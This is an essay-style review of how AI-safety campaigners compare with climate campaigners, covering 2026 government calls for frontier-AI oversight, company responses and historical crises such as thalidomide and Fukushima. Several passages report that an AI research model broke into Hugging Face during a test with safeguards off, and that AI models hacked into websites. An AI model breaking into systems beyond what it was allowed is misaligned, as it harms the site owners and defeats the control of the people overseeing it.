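*Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate campaigners expected too much from disasters. Hurricane Sandy, Pakistan's floods and Europe's heatwaves didn't produce change in proportion to the problem. The essay explains this using the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. On this view, an event such as the Hugging Face break-in will shock people, but they will then hear that it was only a test with the safeguards off and forget it unless a movement keeps up the pressure.

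Governments had not forgotten the Hugging Face attack four months later. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which refers to the attack, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they wanted companies to test advanced models before deployment and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and check compliance. By November, 32 states had signed.

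Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says the Bridgetown summit was prompted by incidents in which AI models hacked into websites. He also says that 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier. A country can mention AI without warning about it, but the subject had clearly moved up governments' agendas, and a few hundred marchers are unlikely to have caused that.

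The essay's claim holds up better when judged by results. The leaders' call is not binding, and its organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown. The 22 did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. The day after the call was launched, Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

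Companies also responded quickly, mostly in ways they chose themselves. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved in the attack. Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development. Ten AI developers later endorsed a separate call from a summit hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

This fits the view that a crisis alone changes what governments talk about more than what they require, but it doesn't show that a movement would have done better. Climate campaigners have brought millions onto the streets, and the Antalya summit still ended without its main agreement. US opposition explains the lack of binding international rules on AI more directly than the size of the marches in London does.

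Crises have led to policy changes both with and without a mass movement. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement when the Fukushima reactors melted down in Japan in 2011, and within months its government decided to close all its nuclear plants. In 1962, after a sedative called thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, the US Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. No mass movement had demanded this, but a senator already had a drug regulation bill before Congress, so a crisis can sometimes be enough if somebody has a law ready.

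The Trump administration has also shown that a government can restrain AI companies without a mass movement or an attack like July's. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, the administration made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of another, with few public rules. Campaigners might welcome the restraint, but they have little influence over a policy that officials adopted quietly and can reverse the same way.

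### Where the climate comparison weakens

According to the essay, billions of people emit greenhouse gases, but a handful of companies and perhaps one or two dozen states matter most for advanced AI. Working with insiders is therefore more promising than it was for climate, because persuading five boards of directors could change the whole industry. This advantage may not last, since researchers at GovAI, a research group quoted in the essay, warn that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows. They want societies to prepare for powerful AI as well as try to prevent harm from it.

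AI's expected benefits make restraint harder to sell. "Nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer," the essay says. That undersells fossil fuels, which heated homes and made whole countries rich. A more important difference is that solar panels and batteries can now replace much of what coal and oil did, while people who want to pause AI can't offer a substitute for a medical discovery delayed by ten years. But Second Thoughts predicts that AI safety measures will cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy supply.

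The scientific case is also less settled for AI than for climate. Thunberg could hand Congress a report from the IPCC. A newer UN panel, on AI, has warned that safeguards can't keep pace with the technology, but that warning falls far short of agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Campaigners who say "listen to the scientists" therefore need to specify which scientists and which claims they mean.

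AI campaigners may also have much less time than climate campaigners. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which took 20 years to end the slave trade and about three more decades to end slavery itself. There is time to build a movement like that if dangerous AI arrives in the 2040s, but anyone who expects it within two years has to rely on people who already have influence. So part of the argument between marchers and insiders is about when dangerous AI will arrive, and neither side can settle that by pointing to what worked for climate campaigners.
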